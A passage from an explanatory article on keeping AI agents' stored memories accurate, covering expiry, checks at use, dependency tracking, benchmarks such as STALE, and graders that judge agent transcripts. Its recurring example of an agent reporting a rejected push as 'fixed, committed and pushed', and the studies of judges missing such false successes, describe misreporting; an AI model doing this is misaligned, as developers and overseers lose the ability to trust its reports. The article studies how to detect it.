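- If a colleague has just added a test that uses Redis, it should update. Each possible situation changes only as much as it must to make R true. R ∧ ¬P stays as it is, and ¬R ∧ P becomes R ∧ P. The agent now knows that the tests need Redis, but they may need PostgreSQL too.

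An agent that mistook the colleague's change for a revision would wrongly rule out PostgreSQL.

The distinction also affects what else needs checking when the Redis note turns out to be false in March. If it was false from the start, the agent misread its evidence in the January session, so the other notes from that session need checking, as does all work that relied on the Redis note. If a colleague replaced Redis in February, the January work is fine and only work done after the replacement is in doubt.

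The failed check often doesn't show which of these happened. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird called Tweety. If someone believed Tweety's wing was sound and now sees evidence that it isn't, they can't tell from that alone whether the wing has just broken or was broken all along. With code, a developer can investigate further by going back to the January version of the project in Git and running the old tests again, although Git doesn't keep old versions of any outside service the tests relied on.

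Dating each stored statement makes the problem easier to handle. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern argue that revision doesn't need a static world, only statements whose truth doesn't change over time. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that putting a time on each statement achieves this. Nothing the colleague does in February changes whether "The tests needed Redis on January 12" is true. An agent can revise that statement if it finds new evidence about January, and keep a separate belief about today.

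### Expiry after a fixed time

The simplest way to avoid stale memories is to delete each one at a fixed age. This needs no access to the project and no judgment, but it works poorly if facts go out of date at unpredictable times.

Suppose facts of some kind have a half-life of 60 days, meaning that half of those still true become false every 60 days. The share still true after t days is 2^(−t/60). After 28 days, when the system deletes the memories, that share is 2^(−28/60) ≈ 0.72, so about 28% of them are already false. If agents write memories at a steady rate, about 15% of those in the store are false at any moment.

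A shorter limit would leave fewer false memories in storage but delete more true ones. Keeping the false share at 5% on the day of deletion would require a limit of between four and five days, and the other 95% of the deleted memories would still be true.

Age doesn't show which memories are the false ones. With a constant half-life, a memory that is still true after 28 days is as likely to last another 28 as one written this morning. In practice, age carries some information because some kinds of fact last longer than others, but a single limit can't suit them all. If notes about line numbers had a half-life of five days, only 2% would still be true after 28 days. If notes about design decisions had a half-life of two years, 97% would be. (These half-lives are assumptions for the sake of the calculation, not measurements.)

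Expiry also doesn't protect against a memory that was false when written, because an agent can act on it until it expires.

### Checking at the moment of use

An agent can instead check a memory when it is about to rely on it. This catches both kinds of false memory if the agent looks at the right evidence, and it tests the claim on the branch the agent is working on. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* recommends treating anything an agent retrieves as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the current environment. The paper warns that a stale memory is as easy to retrieve as a true one, so the agent acts on it with confidence.

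Each check takes time, so it makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that whether a memory needs checking depends on what the agent is about to do, not on the memory alone. If the Redis note is wrong and the agent starts Redis unnecessarily, it wastes a few seconds. An agent about to delete the old customer database should first check its note that nobody uses the database.

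The paper formally defines the problem as choosing how to check a proposed action that depends on a set of connected memories. Given some possible checks with known resource requirements and reliabilities, the agent has to make the action safe enough using the fewest resources, or decline to act. The connections matter because an action may depend on several memories. Deleting the database is safe only if nobody uses it and the backup works, so thoroughly checking the first memory doesn't make the deletion safe if the second is false.

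### Correcting memories when something changes

The third strategy is to correct a memory as soon as the fact behind it changes, so that the old version never reaches later sessions. When the colleague replaces Redis, the same change could correct the note. This requires a link from whatever changed to every memory that depends on it.

*EA-Graph* (2026) ties each claim a coding agent stores about a program's behavior to the piece of code that verified it. If that code changes, the system withdraws the claim instead of leaving the agent to judge whether it still holds. This prevents the withdrawn claim from misleading the agent, but even a harmless edit makes the claim unavailable until someone verifies it again.

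This strategy can miss a memory that was false when written, because there may be no later change to trigger a correction. It can also miss a memory that a later event made false, because the description of that event may not mention anything in the memory, and there may then be no link to follow. The STALE benchmark was built to test this second problem.

A system can also clean up its memories on a schedule. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that reads an agent's memory store and the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store in which the latest values replace stale or contradicted ones. It leaves the old store untouched, so a person can compare the two and reject the new one. But transcripts show only what happened in the agent's sessions. If a colleague replaced Redis by hand and the agent hasn't come across the change in any session, the transcripts will still support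 the old note.

All three strategies deal with memories already in the store. Checking a claim before storing it would be the most efficient way to keep out one that is already false, but researchers have rarely studied this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found 87 works that touched on validation, most of them only by filtering what an agent retrieves later.

### How GitHub Copilot checks its memories

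GitHub Copilot, a set of AI coding tools, checks memories when an agent uses them and also lets them expire. One Copilot agent can store a fact about a repository and another can use it later. Tiferet Gazit, an engineer at GitHub, explains the design using the example of an agent reviewing a pull request. The agent notices that the developer has changed a version number in the client code, the server code and the documentation at the same time. It stores a memory that the version numbers in all three must always match.

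The stored record has four fields. Here is what the Redis note might look like in the same format:

```
subject:    Test setup
fact:       The tests need a local Redis server.
citations:  tests/settings.py:14
reason:     Without Redis, the tests fail at startup.
```

The citations make the check possible, because each one gives a file and a line number where an agent can look for evidence. From there, the process works as follows:

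1. When a session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the agent's prompt.
2. Before applying a memory, the agent reads the cited lines on its current branch.
3. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited location doesn't exist, the agent stores a corrected version.
4. If the citations hold up and the memory is useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date.
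5. If a memory goes unused for 28 days, the system deletes it.

GitHub considered a separate background service that would merge duplicate memories, resolve conflicts and track branches. Gazit writes that this would have been complex and expensive at GitHub's scale, and that agents would still have needed to reconcile memories with the code when they read them. Checking a citation takes only a few read operations, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

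The 28-day expiry limit protects agents from stale memories less than it might seem to, because it mostly removes memories that nobody uses. GitHub's January 2026 notice said, without qualification, that memories expire after 28 days. According to GitHub's documentation as of June, the limit applies to unused memories, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses one. A frequently used memory could therefore last for years, and if it went stale, only the check would protect agents from it.

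The check relies on a model following instructions. The software prompts the agent to read the citations and encourages it to store corrections, but the agent might skip either step. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers in March, and its announcement, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), promised that stale or inaccurate context "is never used". No check of this kind can guarantee that, even if the agent always carries it out, because the cited lines may not contain all the relevant evidence.

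GitHub has since extended the feature without replacing this check. In May, it added personal preferences and, later that month, an off switch for each repository (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). In June, it extended the preferences to companies, where they are off until an administrator allows them (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). GitHub still called the whole feature a public preview in its June documentation.

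### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub's engineers tested the check by planting false memories in repositories. These memories contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Gazit reports that in every test case, agents read the citations, noticed the contradictions and stored corrections, but doesn't say how many cases there were. This is good evidence that agents check citations, but weaker evidence that they catch ordinary stale memories, because a citation to a nonexistent line is much easier to notice than one to a real line that used to support the claim.

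A second test used memories that agents had collected while working on older tasks. The engineers included a disproportionate number from abandoned branches to simulate a messy store. With these memories, Copilot's code reviews improved by 3% in precision (the share of its comments that were right) and by 4% in recall (the share of real problems it found).

GitHub also ran a trial with real developers, only some of whom had the memory feature. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. For code review, 77% of the feedback on Copilot's comments was positive with memory, compared with 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

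The trial tested the whole memory feature, so it doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain in merges came from the checks. The gain could have come almost entirely from having useful memories, or the checks could have prevented a lot of damage. Separating the two effects would take a third group whose agents had the same memories but didn't check them. A merge also shows only that a developer accepted the work, and developers sometimes merge code they later have to revert.

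### The rule used with Claude Code

Claude Code doesn't delete old memories automatically. Anthropic says they stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. The timestamps are meant to help Claude tell which memories are "fresh vs. stale", according to Anthropic's release notes.

 

Third-party accounts of the software describe a more specific rule. *Temporal Freshness & Verification*, a machine-written guide to Claude Code's source code, presents it as an instruction to the model to treat any note about a particular function or file as a claim about the code when the note was written, not the code today. Before relying on such a note, the agent should check that the file still exists or search the code for the function. The guide's example is a two-week-old note to sort lists with a function called quickSort, which someone has since renamed fastSort. An agent that searches for quickSort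 finds nothing, looks further and uses the new name.

Anthropic's public documentation doesn't include this rule, so its exact wording is uncertain. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list of prompts extracted from the published software, describes a similar instruction in the June 22, 2026 version, to check memories against the current files and delete any that conflict with them. The wording may have changed since. In July, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, leaving more to their judgment.

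Another third-party guide, *记忆新鲜度* ("Memory freshness"), describes a warning that Claude Code attaches to any memory more than a day old. The warning gives the memory's age in days and advises the model to check the memory against the current code. According to a comment in the source code, models are poor at date arithmetic, so "47 days ago" is more likely than a raw timestamp to make them treat the memory as possibly outdated.

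The rule about files and functions is useful because it is easy to apply, but it tests only whether something exists. A function may still exist but do something different. *Memory Architecture*, a practitioner's guide, recommends different checks for other kinds of claims, such as querying the running system for a port number or searching Git's history for a decision. When sources disagree, it ranks the current code first, then Git's history, then recent memories, then older ones.

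That ranking works well for facts about the code and less well for plans. If the team decided on Monday to stop using Redis but hasn't started the work, the code still uses Redis and the memory of the decision is still correct. An agent that deleted the memory because the code contradicted it would lose its only record of the decision.

### When the cited line is intact but its meaning has changed

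Suppose that in January an agent stores a memory that the tests need a local Redis server, citing the server's address on line 14 of the test settings. In February, a colleague changes a different file so that the tests start their own small stand-in for Redis. Line 14 is still there, but nothing uses it. An agent that then checks the citation will find the same line, conclude that the tests still need Redis, and perhaps renew the memory with a new date.

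A fingerprint of the cited line would also match. Citing the other file too would catch this change, but somebody would have to know in advance that it mattered. The reliable check is to stop Redis and run the tests.

Code can change its behavior even when nobody has edited the project. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses 521 programming tasks to study agents that store working programs and reuse them as tools. The researchers re-enacted documented changes to Python, such as a change in how it orders items with the same count. They count a stored program as stale only if its own behavior changes. Comparing its text with the original can't reveal that, so they check its output against a reference answer.

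The opposite error is less serious. If someone adds three lines at the top of the settings file, the Redis address moves to line 17 and the citation points to the wrong place, though the memory is still true. *Memory Architecture* recommends storing something an agent can search for, such as the name of the setting, because line numbers go out of date with almost any edit.

### When no file can confirm a preference

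Copilot can also remember how a user likes to work. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) lists commit style, pull request structure and tone as examples. Copilot can't tell from the code whether a user still wants short replies. According to GitHub's documentation, the citations for a preference may include the user's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that the preference still applies.

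A quotation is good evidence that the user expressed the preference that day, but it doesn't show whether they have since changed their mind or meant it only for the task at hand. "Keep it short" may have been about one email. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tries to avoid storing such requests as lasting preferences by instructing its agents not to save temporary information or one-time requests.

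An agent can check a remembered preference against recent behavior, but it has to separate the user's behavior from its own. Suppose it remembers that the user likes one-line commit messages and finds 30 recent commits with one-line messages. If the agent wrote those messages because of the memory, they show only that it has been following its own note. Commits that the user wrote by hand, or the user's corrections to the agent's messages, are better evidence.

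An agent can directly check whether a stored preference is still true only by asking the user. Asking about every preference in every session would defeat the purpose of remembering them, so an agent should save its questions for old preferences that affect something hard to undo. For example, a wrong guess about whether the user likes the agent to push straight to main could put untested code on the live website, while a wrong guess about tone leads to one annoying reply.

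### When the memory came from a false report

Suppose the agent's push was rejected, but the agent reported "fixed, committed and pushed" anyway and then stored the memory "the login fix was committed and pushed to main". The memory was false when written, so its age doesn't indicate whether it is true, and no later change will trigger a correction. If the agent looks for the memory's source in a later session, it will find the earlier report, which matches the memory because both came from the same mistake.

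Renewing a memory can make matters worse. If the agent reads the memory each session, finds the old report and stores the memory again, the date will always be recent even though nobody has ever looked at main. Only evidence other than the agent's own statements should count as a check. Here that means fetching the server's main branch, reading the login code and running the two password tests.

An agent that followed a citation to the login code and checked the claim against it could see that the repair isn't there. Citing the commit's hash would help less, because the commit does exist.

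A memory of a fix can also be only partly true. In *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), Meiklejohn describes meeting the same date-parsing bug for the fourth time. The app had two background programs that fetched data, and the agent had applied a correct fix to only one of them. If an agent had stored "We fixed the date bug" and later checked only the repaired program, it would have confirmed the memory even though the other program still had the bug.

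It may be best not to store such memories at all. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't save anything it can work out from the code, including bug fixes. Git already records what is on main, and that record changes when somebody reverts the fix. A more useful memory would record something Git can't supply, such as why an empty password got through, or that this repository rejects direct pushes to main.

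## Memories made false by events that do not mention them

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that they go to a gym near the office and bike 20 minutes to work, and the assistant stores both facts. In May, the user asks for help setting up electricity in a new apartment in another city. Both memories are now wrong, but the user hasn't mentioned the gym or the commute, and a search for memories about electricity or apartments probably won't find either one.

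The same thing happens with code. Suppose the project with the login bug connects to Redis through the redis-py library, and an agent has noted that the library's `socket_timeout` setting must be at least five seconds, or the slow tests fail. A colleague then replaces redis-py with another library. The note no longer applies, but the commit doesn't mention timeouts, and checking the note's citation won't reveal the problem if the old line is still in the settings file.

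### Implicit conflict

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an *implicit conflict*. A new message creates one if it makes an earlier belief false and nobody has said outright that the belief is out of date. They write the first condition as mₙ ⊨_K ¬v, meaning that the new message mₙ, combined with world knowledge K, implies that the old belief v is false. The world knowledge is essential because a new apartment in another city rules out the old bicycle commute only for a reader who knows that people rarely cycle to work between cities.

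In a *Type I* conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user gives Seattle as their home and, some time later, talks about getting the power and water connected at a new place in Portland. In a *Type II* conflict, a change in one fact undermines a different one. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, so the assistant should stop suggesting that they cycle. The gym and timeout setting examples are both Type II.

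Some of these conflicts are less certain than the definition suggests. In another of the paper's examples, a user settles in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The example is meant to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on vacation. The broken leg will also heal, so an assistant that deletes the cycling habit will be wrong again in a few months.

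The STALE benchmark contains 400 conflicts, each between an old message about an everyday fact, such as a routine or a possession, and a later message that undermines that fact without mentioning it. One language model wrote the old messages and another wrote the later ones. The second model also rejected pairs that were implausible, didn't conflict or made the conflict obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers then expanded each message into a conversation and placed these conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

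Each conflict comes with three questions. For the cyclist, they are:

- **State resolution:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **Premise resistance:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary models, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly. Both models date from early 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

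Questions with a false premise caused the most trouble. On Type I conflicts, Gemini recognized 92% of the outdated beliefs when asked directly but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed them. Some of these failures would do little harm. For example, a bike needs maintenance even if its owner has a broken leg. But people often build old assumptions into their requests, and an assistant that accepts them is not much use as a check.

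### Seeing the new fact and acting on the old one

These failures often occur even when the model has the new message. Chao and colleagues tested this with LightMem, a memory system that retrieves stored entries and passes them to a model. For everyday requests, such as the one for a commute plan, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. For questions with a false premise, 99% of the answers were wrong despite the new evidence.

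LightMem could also have corrected the old entry when the new message arrived. In 60.5% of cases, the old entry was among the three it recalled then, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so a stronger one might well do better with the same entries.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, found a similar gap on a much easier problem. An agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice without stepping into a hole. It had a stored note for each square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". The researchers then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares. The agent could see the whole changed grid, so each outdated note directly contradicted something in view.

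The researchers first asked models to mark the outdated notes. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of marked notes that were outdated with the share of outdated notes the model found, and has a maximum of 1. When the grid was written out as text, the four strongest models averaged above 0.88. When it was shown as a picture, those four models' scores ranged from 0.067 for GLM-5.1 to 0.887 for Qwen3.6-Plus. GLM-5.1 marked a "safe" note as outdated about 5% of the time whether the square was still safe or had become a hole, which suggests it relied on the note and ignored the picture.

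They then had the agents cross the grid. These are GPT-4o's results with the grid as text and the changes clustered together:

| Notes given to the agent | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| All 64, including outdated ones | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| Only those that passed a check against the grid | 32.8% | 31.6% |
| None | 28.8% | 28.0% |

Filtering prevented most of the extra deaths, but the filtered notes were hardly better than no notes. That isn't surprising, because the agent could already see everything the notes might contain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtered notes were slightly worse than none. A fairer test of memory's value would hide part of the grid.

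Perfect filtering, using correct labels supplied by the researchers, brought no detectable improvement over GPT-4o's own filtering. Some agents stepped into a hole even after the filter had removed the note that called it safe. The remaining problem here was how the agent chose its moves, which better memory checking wouldn't have fixed.

### CUPMEM: deciding when the new fact arrives

Filtering the grid notes was easy because each note concerned one square. When a user moves to another city, a memory system first has to work out which memories the move affects. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that does this as soon as the new message arrives:

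1. It extracts any change in the user's situation and files it in a fixed scheme of categories, such as location or health.
2. It collects the memories in that category, those in categories that a model thinks the change could affect, and a few others from a search of the whole store.
3. A model decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question comes in, only the active memories count as current facts. Stale ones remain available as history, and an "unknown" stops the assistant from falling back on the old value.

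For the user who moved, the second step could retrieve the memories about the gym and the commute, even though neither resembles a message about electricity. The assistant might not know the user's new gym, but it could stop recommending classes at the old one.

The benchmark results, with Type I first and Type II second in each pair, were:

| System | Recognized the old belief as outdated | Rejected the false premise | Acted on the new situation | Overall |
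|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |

CUPMEM made a weak model much better at recognizing outdated beliefs, but its lead over Gemini comes mostly from questions with a false premise. On ordinary requests, which are probably the most common in practice, it still failed more than half the time and did worse than Gemini. It also depends on fixed categories built around a user's health, home and routines, which have no obvious place for a timeout setting.

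*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for implicit conflicts later, when an agent rejoins a team that has kept working without it. One pass lists every event during the absence that might undermine a memory, and a stricter second pass judges each pair of event and memory. The researchers rebuilt STALE's Type II cases to fit this setting, and TRACE scored 88.8% on them with Gemini 3 Flash. The best simpler method they tested scored 70.3% on the same cases, so the 88.8% isn't comparable with the original 55.2%. On a smaller set, with a Qwen model, CUPMEM scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used about four times as many tokens.

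### Storing the reasons for a belief

CUPMEM and TRACE both must guess which memories a change affects. An older approach is to record what each belief depends on, so that a program can follow the links later. Jon Doyle built such a program, a *truth maintenance system*, in 1979. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a simplified version, in which each reason has three parts, (I, O, c). The system holds belief c if it holds every belief in the list I and none in the list O.

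Take three beliefs about the project:

- **A:** The project connects to Redis through redis-py.
- **B:** `socket_timeout` must be at least five seconds, or the slow tests fail.
- **C:** The slow tests can't run on the small test server, where `socket_timeout` is fixed at two seconds.

The agent read A in the code, so A needs no other belief to support it. B depends on A, and C depends on B:

```
({},  {}, A)
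({A}, {}, B)
({B}, {}, C)
```

At first the system holds A, B and C. When the colleague replaces redis-py, somebody removes the reason for A, and the system drops A because it has no other reason for it. It then drops B, whose only reason requires A, and C, which depends on B. The system does this by following the recorded reasons, without interpreting the three sentences.

Suppose there is a fourth belief, D, that the small server has too little memory for the slow tests. If the agent also recorded the reason `({D}, {}, C)`, the system would keep C even if it dropped B. The system keeps a belief as long as at least one chain of reasons leads to it from beliefs that need no support, so it doesn't keep two beliefs that support only each other.

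The list O is for exceptions. With the reason `({A}, {E}, B)`, where E is "a newer version of redis-py ignores this setting", the system holds B until E is added.

A dropped belief may still be true. The new library may well need a five-second timeout too, but the agent no longer has grounds to say so. The system also keeps the reasons for B and C, so if the colleague goes back to redis-py and somebody restores A, both return without any new work.

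The system does need somebody to withdraw A, because it cannot detect that "we switched libraries" conflicts with "the project uses redis-py". But this conflict concerns a single fact, and language models handle such conflicts better than indirect ones. Dependency records can therefore reduce an indirect (Type II) conflict to a single-fact (Type I) conflict plus some bookkeeping.

### PACMI: cascades in an agent's memory

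Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to memories written in ordinary language. Their system stores memories in a graph that links each memory to the ones that depend on it. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with existing memories and marks any that the evidence directly replaces as *superseded*. A program then follows the links and marks memories that a superseded memory supported as *needs verification*, and decisions that used those memories as *historical only*. Everything else stays *active*.

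In their example, an agent has recommended a hotel and then learns that it is sold out on January 10. The memory that the hotel was available is superseded, the claim based on that memory needs verification, and the decision to book is kept only as history. Another memory about the same hotel stays active because it doesn't depend on availability. A system that discarded everything similar to the outdated memory might have discarded this one too.

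The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one with an outdated premise and one about the past. PACMI got 99% of the answers right, with 3 errors. The best of the five alternatives, a system that links related memories without tracking whether they are still valid, got 90% right, with 29 errors. The difference (p < 0.00001) came entirely from the questions with outdated premises. A version of CUPMEM scored 80%, but it was simplified and didn't look for indirect effects.

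A system that rewrote outdated memories in place scored only 42% on the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the answers. This is a good reason to mark old memories as outdated instead of deleting them.

The evidence for the cascade itself is weaker. Turning it off raised the number of errors from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Turning off a separate step that compares each question with the superseded memories caused far more errors, 50 on the outdated premises alone. Each case had only six old memories, and the model was given five entries at a time, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without the cascade. In a store with thousands of memories, the right ones would be less likely to appear together.

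PACMI also received the links as part of the test data. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that their results show what a system can do once it has the links, not whether it can find them.

### Links that nobody recorded

Several of the same researchers tackled that problem in a second paper, *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used a system called Tether, in which a language model writes the links itself. In their simulated conversations, an agent checks software and other products before publishing them. For example, it records that a library passed verification. The library uses an AI model signed with a security key. Many conversations later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, which means the library would no longer pass. The user then asks the agent to publish the library.

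With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that would have failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, which marks a stored "passed" as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed, the agent published 0.3% of them and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. When the agent with separate facts could see the whole store, it still published 25% of those items, so Tether's dependency links prevented errors that seeing the whole store did not.

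These results depend on the agent learning about a link at the same time as it records the verdict. The unsafe share rose to 9.4% when the user described the links in a separate conversation before the verification, and was 22.1% when the description came afterward. Nearly all the errors came from missing links. The agent wrongly published 40 of the 81 items whose chain was missing a link, and 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete.

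Somebody stated those links at some point, but nobody tells an assistant that their choice of gym depends on where they live. The assistant could infer this when it stores the memory, but the choice also depends on the user's health, their budget and the gym staying open, and the assistant can't list everything that might make the memory false. A search like CUPMEM's, which looks for what a new event could affect, can find a link that nobody recorded, though it can also miss one or invent one. It makes sense to use recorded links for stated dependencies, such as software versions, and a model's judgment for the rest.

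### Withdrawing memories that are still true

Long before AI agents had memories, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors raised a different objection. They argued that people rarely remember why they believe something, and that they shouldn't drop a belief that has caused no trouble just because their original reason for it is gone. Gärdenfors added that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a reason.

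Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much effort recording reasons takes. He added that the alternative, ranking beliefs by how reluctant one is to give them up, would probably take at least as much effort if it captured the same information. A program can also record reasons without always acting on them. To satisfy Harman, it could give every belief an extra reason to be kept until somebody directly challenges it.

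For an agent's memory, that last suggestion would bring back the original problem. Nobody directly challenges the note about `socket_timeout`, so the agent would keep it after the team replaced the library. Reasons for a belief also stop holding more often in software than Gärdenfors assumed for beliefs in general, because teams routinely replace libraries and revoke keys.

But cascades also withdraw some true memories. Once a newer version appears, Tether treats everything built on the old one as suspect, so it withdrew 9.6% of the stored passes that were still correct. PACMI's tests can't show how often PACMI makes this mistake, because in those tests every memory downstream of a change was affected by it.

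A wrong withdrawal matters less when the agent can easily check the memory again. Tether's agent only has to repeat a verification. *MemShift* (2026) points out that build systems, which regenerate the parts of a program affected by a change, benefit from this kind of invalidation because their rebuild is deterministic. The note about timeouts can't be rebuilt that way. An agent would have to run the slow tests with the new library and draw a fresh conclusion, which could also be wrong. To check the memory about the gym, it would have to ask the user.

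An agent can do without links if it can easily run more checks. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried discarding every stored pass whenever anything failed. This was as safe as Tether for items with a failed dependency, and it stayed safe when the links came in separate conversations, but it required 32% more checks. They advise verifying everything when an agent's links are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

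## Who does the grading and what the grader sees

Suppose the server rejects an agent's push to main, but the agent still reports "fixed, committed and pushed", and the developer wants an independent grader to check the work. Another company's model, reading the transcript, would find a push command and a confident closing message but no error, because the agent never opened the file that contained the rejection. It might well pass the work. A fresh copy of the agent's own model with access to the server could fetch main, see that the repair is missing and fail the work.

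Suppose one grader is another company's model that reads a record the worker agent partly wrote, and a second is a fresh copy of the worker that gets its evidence from the server. Either could be called independent. The first doesn't share the worker's habits, while the second probably shares many of them. But for catching a false report, the grader's evidence usually matters more than its habits.

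Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the `/goal` command in Claude Code, which has a small, fast model decide after each turn whether the agent has met a condition. This model reads the conversation but can't call tools, so Anthropic advises choosing conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command exiting with status 0. By contrast, the grader in Anthropic's Outcomes feature uses the same model as the worker agent but starts fresh and inspects the finished work with tools (Nowicki and Bhat, *Outcomes*, 2026).

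### Five model judges reading transcripts

Advani tested how well language-model graders, known as judges, could spot false success in the customer-service runs from tau2-bench. The test set had about 295 runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, genuine successes and honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

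The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

The judges worked under five conditions: with the full transcript, without the closing message, with a checklist of five things to verify, with all the agent's prose removed, and with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the official task specification, including the expected actions, which the agent never had.

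| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
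| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No score exceeded 0.65. Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident language as a sign of success. For the three judges examined, suspicion scores averaged 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent used phrases admitting failure than when it used phrases claiming completion, whatever the actual outcome.

Confident closing messages can't fully explain the judges' errors. Removing the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini somewhat, barely helped Llama, and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Even when given the expected actions, the judges often failed to notice that the agent's tool calls didn't match them.

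Advani also gave three judges the lists of app calls from AppWorld, and the best AUROC was 0.54. This is weaker evidence against the judges, because the test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in every run, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" with full confidence each time and scored 0.5.

None of the judges could query the simulated company's database, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The results therefore don't show how a current model would do, or how these models would have done with access to the database.

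### A classifier that counts words

Advani then trained a much simpler program on runs whose results were known. It counts the words and pairs of words in the closing message, gives less weight to common ones, and estimates how likely the run is to be a false success. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge.

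A company may have time to review only the most suspicious 10% of its runs. At that flag rate, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs and catch about 50 of the false successes. The other 50 or so flags would be false alarms.

The comparison isn't quite like for like because, going by the published figures, false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the judge would catch about 11 of them, or 16%, so the classifier would still catch more. Only about 11% of the judge's flags would be right, compared with 58% in its own test and 50% for the classifier.

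The classifier transfers poorly to new domains. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simpler version recovered to 0.79–0.83, but the version behind the 72% figure got worse. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs to review, and checking the actual state when the stakes are high.

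### Newer judges that read transcripts

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a better judge, the Universal Verifier, for agents that operate computers. It wrongly passed almost no failed runs, while two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, wrongly passed at least 45% and 22% of them, respectively. Giving the older judges the same underlying model helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from how the researchers organized the judging. Baek and colleagues also found that their model judge could generally detect from the tool calls when an agent had claimed success without doing the task. For example, it caught the welcome email that lacked the staff handbook.

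These results show that a judge can grade well from a transcript if the transcript contains the evidence. In the handbook case, the tool calls showed an email with no attachment. The transcript of the rejected push contains no evidence of whether the push succeeded, so even a perfect judge could say only that it is unconfirmed.

### The same judge with different evidence

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) varied what a judge could see but kept its model and instructions the same. The judges looked for harm, such as a stolen file or payment card, rather than unfinished work, but evidence of either can be in the transcript or in the outcome. One judge read the transcript, including the agent's final message. Another had read-only access to the files and websites the agent left behind, but did not see the transcript. A third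 had both the transcript and the read-only access.

This table shows the share of real harms that the judges found in three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Transcript only | Outcome only | One judge with both | Either of the two separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and commands | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Web browser | 23% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| OS-Harm (desktop computer use) | 67% | 64% | 69% | 77% |

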